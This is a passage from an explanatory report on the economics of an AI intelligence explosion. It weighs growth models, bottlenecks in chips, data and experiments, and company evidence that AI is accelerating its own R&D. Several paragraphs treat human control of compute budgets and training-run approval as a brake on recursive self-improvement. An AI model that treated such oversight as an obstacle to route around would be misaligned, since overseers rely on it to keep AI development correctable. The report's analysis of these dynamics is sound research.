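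| Outcome if people always do some tasks | growth eventually falls to a low rate | growth eventually falls to a low rate |

In the first scenario, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually take over every task or leave a few to people. The second scenario is far faster, but still much slower than a takeoff over days or months. A newer set of slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), raises both paths a little. The slow one reaches 3.0% instead of 2.9% at the last point marked, and the fast one reaches 13% instead of almost 10%.

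Both scenarios use the same elasticity between tasks. What separates a 2.5% economy from an exploding one is how fast machines improve and therefore how fast they take over the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback in a number Φ, which plays the same role as θ in the growth condition derived earlier, with an explosion if it is above 1. It is approximately:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth of total output

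With an automation rate of 1.7% a year, Φ is about (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or just under 1. With 4%, it is about 2. The slow scenario is so close to the threshold that an automation rate of 1.8% would move it past. But crossing the threshold by a small margin would hardly matter this century. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the time until infinite income gives about 500 years for an economy growing at 2% a year with a Φ of 1.1.

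### The critics' replies

A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor mainly disputes the paper's rate of automation. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, based on a forecast that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. It argues that once machines do all the work that growth requires, the elasticity between human and automated tasks no longer matters. Other bottlenecks, such as energy, would remain. The post also notes that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that learn many kinds of task at once.

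This reasoning is correct in the model, but its premise may not be plausible. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1% by 2030, the automation rate would have to average about 42% a year, roughly 25 times the rate since 1950. The post supports its forecast with METR's finding that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks. But those tasks are done on a computer, and the post extends the trend to physical work without comparable measurements. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, since they took more than 20 years to get from the first successful desert races to the streets.

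The objection is more persuasive for AI research than for the economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. An AI company needs none of these to train a better AI model. They slow research in the paper only because its economic model has a single kind of output, part of which funds research. Anything that holds back the economy then holds back research in proportion. A forecast of slow economic growth from this model is therefore weak evidence against a fast takeoff in software.

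Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also points out that the model has one stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task, so it cannot represent AI research that mainly improves AI. Coey expects companies to direct their research at whichever tasks are holding them up, since solving those would be worth the most. That would certainly shorten the time growth takes, but as the earlier example with fixed proportions showed, extra effort on a bottleneck does not change how the difficulty rises.

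Coey also suggests adding digital workers, AI systems that do a person's tasks and that companies can copy. In a sense, Jones and Tonetti's model already includes them, because it counts AI as capital and lets capital do any task it is good enough at. But digital workers could multiply faster than capital does in the model, where it accumulates through ordinary investment, because a company can copy a trained AI as often as its chips allow. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is vastly easier than building a model that contains them.

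Jones and Tonetti come closest to answering their critics with their second, faster scenario. Jones showed only the slow scenario in February 2026. The fast one was in the paper by the end of March, less than three weeks after Coey's essay, though the paper does not cite the essay. Jones and Tonetti regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect the real transition to be a mixture. The revision addresses the complaint that they had considered only a continuation of the past, but not the complaint about AI research, because the model still has a single stock of ideas.

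Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of its dangers forward. Profiting from a chain of tasks requires strengthening nearly every link, but breaking just one, for example by hacking the financial system, can be enough to do great damage.

### Repeated work and friction

Jones and Tonetti assume that twice as much research effort produces new ideas twice as fast, if those ideas are equally hard to find. AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputes this for AI agents in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026). He accepts that AI systems are becoming central to building their successors, but he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight because friction and repetition grow with the number of agents.

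Lambert describes three kinds of friction. The first is that agents do well at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers have to balance many goals. He recalls AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of machine learning models, which caused great excitement while he was a doctoral student but never changed his job. The second is that copies of the same model tend to propose the same solutions, and people still have to direct them. One researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some can handle 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The third is that people will continue to decide who gets computing power worth billions of dollars.

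Lambert expects linear progress, which has no ceiling, but he also writes that adding agents brings "strict saturation", which sounds like one. Both could be true if agents repeat each other's work. Suppose 100 useful ideas are within reach of the current AI model, and each agent finds one of them at random. Ten agents find about ten different ideas, 100 find about 63, and 1,000 find practically all of them. A million would find no more. But when the company puts those ideas to use, others may come within reach. If each round of research opens up another 100 ideas and always takes the same time, progress is linear. If better models instead double the number of ideas found each round, to 200 and then 400, growth is exponential even though most of the agents' work in every round is wasted.

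Repetition therefore limits what a company can gain from more copies of one model. It could also limit progress from one model to the next if better models don't have a wider range of ideas. Lambert gives no data on whether they do, but he thinks the next major change of method will not come from AI systems that are good mainly at refining existing methods.

Duplicated work can slow progress without imposing even a temporary ceiling. In Whitfill and Wu's model from the previous section, the returns to software research, r, are proportional to m, the exponent that allows for duplicated effort. Suppose r is 1.5 when m is 1, so that progress accelerates. If m is 0.5, doubling the number of agents raises their useful output by only 41%, and r falls to 0.75, so progress slows down even though adding agents always helps. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, the same change would lower Φ from about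 2 to about 1, all else equal.

Estimates of r from the history of research already reflect the work that human researchers duplicate, since they also read the same papers and pursue the same ideas. Lambert's argument justifies lowering those estimates only to the extent that AI agents duplicate each other's work more than people do. This is plausible for copies of a single model. A company could reduce the duplication by training several different models or by having its agents keep a shared record of what they have tried, though either would use some of its chips.

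Supervision puts a hard limit on how many agents a company can use, but only while people do the supervising. If each of a company's 1,000 researchers can direct 40 agents, the company can use 40,000 agents, and chips to run more would be wasted. Lambert expects AI supervisors to run into the same difficulty soon. Even if they do, the number of agents that one AI supervisor can direct could rise with each new model.

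He thinks human control over budgets would last longer, because managers will not hand over billions of dollars' worth of computing power to agents running experiments by themselves. He does not think this slows the work much at present, but its effect would grow as the rest of the work sped up. If managers approved large training runs once a month, each generation of AI would take at least a month, however quickly the agents worked. Ord's result on generation times implies that growth under that rule could still be exponential but not explosive.

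## Whether AI can enlarge its supply of chips, data and experiments

An AI system that runs short of chips might help to make more of them. If so, a scarce factor holds up progress only until its supply expands, which could take weeks for a new chip design and years for a new factory.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, training data and the programs that direct a model's work. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

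| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates through this loop alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a leading model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | months to adapt factories, and many months to print the new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

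The last column refers to effective compute, which counts both chips and software efficiency. The percentages are very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The three researchers explain their reasoning in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

The slowest loop is also the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles the rate at which they can build more, as long as raw materials hold out. Any improvement in the robots' design then makes each doubling faster than the last. Software progress may not accelerate in the same way, because new ideas get harder to find. In chip technology, each past doubling of research inputs has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs include equipment as well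 as researchers, so adding AI researchers alone would achieve less. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a roughly 90% chance of acceleration if all three loops are running. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to delay acceleration than to prevent it.

They expect AI to take over software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research is more varied, depends on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, and needs physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

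This order makes several kinds of takeoff possible. Software might improve a thousandfold quickly, then stall until hardware improves. It might instead improve a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI could then speed up chip making without a noticeable pause. Or progress in software and chip technology might not accelerate by itself, in which case AI progress would start at roughly the 2020–2024 pace and speed up only as robots built more factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find all three fairly plausible. They consider Bostrom's takeoff of minutes to days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a model takes months.

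### How far away the physical limits are

The limits in the table come from simple calculations in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the same three researchers. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI system to match the best human experts takes 10²⁹ calculations to train, learning as efficiently as the brain would be a 10⁵-fold improvement. The researchers estimate that improving on the brain could multiply this by another 10⁴ to 10¹², partly because people spend little of their lives in focused study. The combined improvement is between 10⁹-fold and 10¹⁷-fold. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10¹³, slightly above the figure in the table.

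Energy limits how much computation chips can do. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ calculations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information, permits about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If each calculation erases ten bits, chips could become about three million times more efficient. But the current type of chip can become only about 200 times more efficient, and the rest of the improvement would require a different technology.

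AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and the researchers think this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold, so the energy available to AI chips could grow about 300,000-fold in total. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would multiply that by another billion.

These distant limits matter less to a takeoff than what existing technology allows. A 200-fold gain in chip efficiency and a 100-fold larger share of electricity together give 20,000 times as much computing power. At the recent growth rate of tenfold a year, reaching that level would take a little over four years. To go beyond it, AI would have to invent a new kind of chip or greatly expand the energy supply, and both take a long time to build.

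### Research sectors that speed each other up

The loops also strengthen each other. Better software makes AI more useful to chip designers, and better chips can run more AIs doing software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links as an "innovation network", in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive.

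Their model has two kinds of feedback. The technological kind occurs when progress in one research sector helps another, as when better chips help software research. The economic kind occurs when higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns work against both, since each sector's ideas get harder to find as it advances. Growth is explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns.

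A simplified version of such a network shows how this condition works. Suppose the economy spends a fixed share of its output on running AI workers. Their number depends on software efficiency S, computing power per dollar H and output Y, all multiplied together, so its growth rate is the sum of the three growth rates:

g = g_S + g_H + g_Y

Let a_S, a_H and a_Y be the shares of tasks that AI does in software research, hardware research and the production of goods. Let r_S and r_H be the values of r, the returns to research, for software and hardware. If tasks multiply together and growth is steady, AI workers raise the growth of software by r_S × a_S × g, of hardware by r_H × a_H × g, and of output by a_Y × g. Adding these up gives:

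g = (r_S a_S + r_H a_H + a_Y) × g + outside growth

Outside growth is whatever people contribute. The sum in brackets works like k in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. If the sum is below 1, the feedback multiplies outside growth by a limited amount, and if it is above 1, growth is explosive.

Suppose AI does all software research and nothing else, and r_S is 0.8. The sum is then 0.8, so there is no explosion. If AI also does 5% of the tasks in the other two sectors, and r_H is 5 as in the historical record, the sum rises to 0.8 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.1. A little automation of chip research can therefore make up for low software returns, but if r_H is 2, the sum is only 0.95, which is still too low for an explosion.

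*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies. If improvements spread between companies, the industry can amplify its own progress even when no single company can.

The simplified condition leaves out delays, which could matter a great deal. In the example, software feedback is fast but below 1, and slow hardware feedback supplies most of the difference. Growth would then be only about as fast as the hardware allowed, just as delayed neutrons set the pace in Fermi's reactor.

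### The six-year simulation and its bottlenecks

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that explosive growth in the full model depends on labour's share of income, the diminishing returns in each technology sector and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Their estimates of diminishing returns come from earlier studies of research productivity. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, 13% is enough to make growth explosive, and 8% is enough to double long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research counts for several times as much as automating one in goods production, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware.

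They also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. According to the column, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. When AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches infinite output, or a singularity, within six years.

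Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call this an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation. The timing depends on how far the economy is above the threshold. If it is only just above, output might take many decades to reach infinity. The simulation also assumes that tasks multiply together, so the tasks people still do can never cap output.

If tasks are complements, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and the acceleration fades. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this.

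In a CES function with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the feedback keeps its strength only if the ratio of AI tasks to human tasks doubles whenever AI labour quadruples. If AI does half the tasks at first, it has to do two thirds of them when AI labour has grown fourfold, 80% at 16-fold and 94% at 256-fold. If AI labour grew tenfold a year, the share of tasks left to people would eventually have to fall by about two thirds every year. Jones and Tonetti's figure for past automation was 1.7% a year. AI companies might manage the faster rate in their own research, but it is hard to imagine in construction or nursing.

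### What a steady supply of new chips adds

The number of chips would keep growing during a takeoff even if AI did nothing to help. This steady growth does not change the threshold for an explosion, because in the equation for g it counts as outside growth, which raises g without affecting the sum in brackets.

Suppose AI does all software research, r_S is 0.7, and AI does nothing in the other sectors. The sum across sectors is then 0.7, so the feedback multiplies outside growth by 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. If the stock of chips doubles every seven months, effective compute doubles about every two months. This is much faster than today, but the doubling time stays constant, because chips and software efficiency each grow exponentially and so does their product. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, the stock of chips would have to grow at an ever faster rate, which would require AI to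 speed up chip technology or chip production.

Steady growth in chips matters more if chips and research labour are complements, because each new chip then raises the maximum pace of research. Research that would otherwise have stalled could keep growing as fast as the supply of chips allowed.

### Whether AI would run short of data

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves a model with separate software, hardware and data sectors to future work. Data may need separate treatment because AI companies cannot simply buy more of it the way they can buy more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists slow growth in data among the factors that might hold back software progress.

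Sceptics argue that AI has improved by learning from exponentially growing amounts of data, and that this growth cannot continue. Language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. If AI needed millions of worked examples of every job, collecting them could take decades.

In 2026, Forethought replied that better software, by definition, achieves the same results with less computing power and data, so a software explosion does not require a growing supply of data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments. An AI system that was superhuman at AI research could look for a way to learn from as few examples as people need, which is possible, since people already do it.

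A learning method that works inside a data centre might fail in a hospital or a workshop. Forethought replies that learning methods transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the method behind the program AlphaZero can learn both games. Engineers developed the transformer, the standard design of language models, for text, and it also works for images and sound. These examples support Forethought's view, but each method still needed plenty of data in the new field. Forethought admits it is unclear how much less data language models need than they used to.

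High-quality data is harder to replace than large amounts of ordinary data. OpenAI has reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for longer or by setting itself tasks whose answers it can check. AI would also lack written material to learn from about techniques it had just invented, whereas today's models learned about the transformer from the millions of posts and programs people have written about it.

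Forethought expects both problems to slow a software explosion but not to stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. If one step would have taken four months and the next one month, making each 50% longer means they take six months and six weeks, so the second is still faster. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

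This conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. Suppose three steps would take 10, 8 and 6.4 months without the handicap, but it multiplies those times by 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4. The steps then take 15, 18 and 21.6 months, so progress slows down. This could happen if good examples became steadily harder to make and check as AI improved, but nobody has measured whether they do.

One commenter on Forethought's article suspected that an explosion might be impossible until AI can learn from about as few examples as people can, because good judgement about which experiments to run comes from experience, and there is little of it at the frontier of research. Forethought accepts a version of this argument for the period before the explosion. It thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because AI has plenty of code to learn from but little record of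 good research judgement.

AI could learn ordinary jobs more easily once it needed few examples. If 1,000 people in one job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such recordings with a firm that could sell their expertise to competitors. Even so, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

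But recordings capture only what people already know how to do. Nobody can record the ten-year effects of a drug that a chemist invented last month. A system that needed fewer examples could learn from fewer patients, but it would still have to wait ten years for the results.

### Delays that intelligence can and cannot shorten

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which the only delay in making faster chips is the time researchers spend thinking. The researchers are AIs that run on the chips they design, so each time chips double in speed, they finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, and chips in the model become infinitely fast after four years.

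Now suppose that half of those first two years goes into building equipment, which faster designers can't speed up. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and 1.25 years, and no doubling ever takes less than one. After four years, chips are four times as fast instead of infinitely fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly progress can build on itself.

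AI could shorten design and planning the most, for example by comparing thousands of chip layouts in simulation or working out the order in which to build a factory. Existing factories can start printing some new chip designs within weeks. However, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that producing as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year at recent rates. A company could get enough for its own training runs sooner by claiming a larger share of the new chips.

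They also argue that the slowest parts of a loop need not set its pace. AI would speed up the quick parts first and then use the gains to shorten the slow ones, and some of the slowest work, such as basic materials science, contributes little to progress in chips. This argument is convincing for chip design, where engineers can improve the product without waiting for new materials, but less so for chip production, because a new factory can't make any chips until someone has built and installed its machines. More construction crews could build more factories at once, but the first would not open much sooner.

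Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use fruit flies to argue that production could eventually become extremely fast. A fly grows from egg to adult in about a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in theory the number of flies, and of fly brains, could double about once a day. They acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can. Getting started would also be a problem, because engineers would have to use today's slow factories to build the first ones that could copy themselves.

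Biological trials are harder still to speed up. AI could choose better drugs to test and design trials that need fewer patients, but a trial that measures five-year survival would still take five years. A blood test that predicted survival could give an answer much sooner, but doctors would first need evidence that the prediction was reliable. If old patient records contained that evidence, AI might find it within hours. If not, someone would have to run at least one long trial. Such trials could delay new medicines for years, but they would hardly delay AI research, which seldom depends on biological trials.

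## What AI companies' own work shows about bottlenecks so far

By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work at the companies that build them. If bottlenecks were severe, these companies would become much faster at some tasks without producing better models much sooner. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves, although Anthropic later let METR examine its internal data.

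### Anthropic's measures of its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The true share may be higher because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's lines. The remainder also includes code that no person typed.

AI can write most of a company's code without doing most of its research. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its work on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt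 while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

Five days later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to the card, the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
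| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | over 80% | May 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | second quarter of 2026 |
| Researchers' own estimates of their output, compared with having no AI | about 4 times (median of 130 people) | March 2026 |
| Share of research and development that Claude leads | 26% | August 2026 |
| Pace of development | no sustained doubling due to AI | September 2026 |

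Ordinary arithmetic explains much of the apparent inconsistency between the last row and the others. In METR's model of how researchers divide their time, described earlier, an eightfold rise in code gives researchers roughly a 2.8-fold gain. If labour and computing power multiply, and labour has a weight of one third, that gain speeds up software research by about 40%. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, the overall pace rises by only 20%. So code output could rise eightfold without doubling the pace of progress, even if no task imposed a ceiling.

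The eightfold figure also overstates the gain, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it measures the quantity of code, not its value. Some of the extra code is for work nobody would have done otherwise. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought these would have taken a person four years, but although the fixes were useful, they did not save the company four years of research.

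Employees' estimates also have problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report and recommended that the company reword its staff surveys, question more people and offer more precise answer options. Anthropic suspects the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

### The work that fell behind

Code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code than people could keep up with. The company responded with an automated reviewer, which also runs on Claude. In a test on past code changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. So AI can do part of the review, but it cannot yet replace people, because it would have missed about two thirds of those bugs.

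Anthropic's employees also came up with more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Faster work had left them with more choices to make, and Claude's judgement was weaker than its ability to carry out instructions. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up code for training a small AI model, the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. But the goal and scoring method were fixed in advance, and the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is.

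To test models' judgement, Anthropic looked for moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the session up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of these 129 cases. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

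In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

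Anthropic argues that choosing problems may be less of a bottleneck than it seems. It says that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. On this view, AI could speed up research a great deal even if people always chose the research direction. By Amdahl's law, though, the time people spent choosing would cap the overall speed-up.

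### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. These figures measure running time, not how much the agents achieved.

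People still had to help with longer tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks and counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of help.

Even brief interventions limit how many agents a person can use. If a six-hour task needs 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, the researcher saves over five and a half hours on each one but can handle at most 24 in an eight-hour day.

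Other bottlenecks at OpenAI have eased. Agents are good at finding faults in the company's research systems, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few came. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though agents may not explain the whole increase, since more computing power was also available by then. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and it thinks computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

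In August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, a new model that might have had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved most of them to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. The interruption therefore left few chips idle, though the figures don't measure whether the replacement work was as valuable.

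### Studies that separate stages of work

Research outside these two companies also shows larger gains in the early stages of a project than in the finished product. He et al. (2026) studied 802 developers and found 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared codebase. This count doesn't cover the review that each proposal still needs, which is the stage that held up Anthropic. It would also rise if developers split the same work into smaller proposals.

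Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. The stages between writing code and releasing it must have lagged, or much of the new code was never meant for release. Amdahl's law can reproduce both numbers if coding takes 36% of the work, since making that part 2.8 times as fast makes the whole project 1.3 times as fast. Developers might also have put more changes into each release, in which case the number of releases understates the gain.

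In case studies by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), AI agents did the engineering for two research papers, but the original researchers rejected the results. The agents apparently lacked judgement, such as in deciding which experiments would support a claim. However, two papers is a very small sample, and researchers may be unusually strict about work on their own question.

### How strong the feedback is

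To find out whether such gains could start an intelligence explosion, one has to know how much a better model speeds up work on the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people apply it to everything from slight feedback to full automation. It defines three separate conditions instead:

- AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost.
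- Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute.
- An intelligence explosion occurs when capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Automating research does not alone guarantee that AI progress will accelerate, because the returns to research may be too low. A company might also keep employing people after AI could replace them.

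The paper estimates the strength of the feedback loop described earlier by multiplying three numbers: the returns to research, the gain in capability from better algorithms, and the gain in research effort from greater capability. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

The paper sets the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score described earlier. The loop therefore sustains itself only if 4.5 more points double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

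The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI has since made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

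Feedback of 0.56 could still double the pace of progress, even though AI could not sustain any acceleration by itself. By the formula for Yudkowsky's chain reaction, feedback of that strength eventually multiplies growth from outside sources by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3.

The estimate is very rough. The fourfold gain comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the paper says it is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. However, the recent gain per point could be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the first eight points multiplied researchers' productivity by 1.3 and the next eight by 3.1, the total gain would still be about fourfold, but the recent gain would be 15% per point, right at the threshold. The paper cites ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

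The threshold may also have risen. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than algorithms improve, the returns to research are below 1, and each point of capability has to raise productivity by more than 15%.

Other models in the paper describe a "growth spurt" that ends when AI runs out of things it can easily improve, either because the remaining parts of training limit the gains or because the improved parts are near their maximum efficiency. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expects agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, because they can test changes cheaply. Pre-training, the long first stage of training, is harder to improve because testing a change at full scale takes much longer and costs more.

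AI progress might also speed up only in narrow abilities. AI could become far better at tasks with answers it can check, such as mathematics and making code run faster, and use those abilities to improve its own algorithms. Its skill at less well-defined work might rise much more slowly, so the effect on most of the economy would be small.

In a separate note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

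### Why a steady trend settles little

The best score from any company on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. There is no sign in either figure that the frontier suddenly sped up when agents took over most of the coding.

Other work may have held back the benefits of faster coding, or the feedback may have been real but still too weak to see. Suppose AI raises the pace by 5% in one year and 10% in the next. The index would rise by 14.7 points in the first year and 15.4 in the second. If the gain doubles again to 20% in the third year, the index would rise by 16.8 points. If a bottleneck limits the gain to, say, 12.5%, it would rise by 15.8. That difference is no larger than the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

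AI could be contributing a lot even if the trend is steady, because progress might have slowed without the agents if research problems were getting harder. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. It adds that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

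*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also warns that benchmark scores may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. It proposes tracking other quantities, including capital's share of spending on AI research. A shift in spending from people to chips would suggest that machines were taking over more of the work, though it would not show whether research had sped up.

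### Faster progress at Anthropic

Stronger evidence of acceleration came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and interviews with staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

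METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If half of the earlier progress came from software, software progress must have become about 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

METR's scores for internal models that finished training between July and October do not fit the explanation that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting acceleration. Someone who looked only at public models could argue for that explanation, as thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

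This may be why Epoch AI's index, which covers models that outsiders can test, showed no similar change. A single company can also improve faster than the frontier for a while by catching up with its rivals. METR's finding therefore does not show that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

The report also doesn't quite show that AI alone doubled Anthropic's pace. If AI caused between half and all of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it would have raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times what it was. That range ends just below the doubling that Anthropic uses as a threshold in its safety policy, although the top of METR's confidence interval is well above it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

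Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it relied on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

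### Whether METR found a bottleneck

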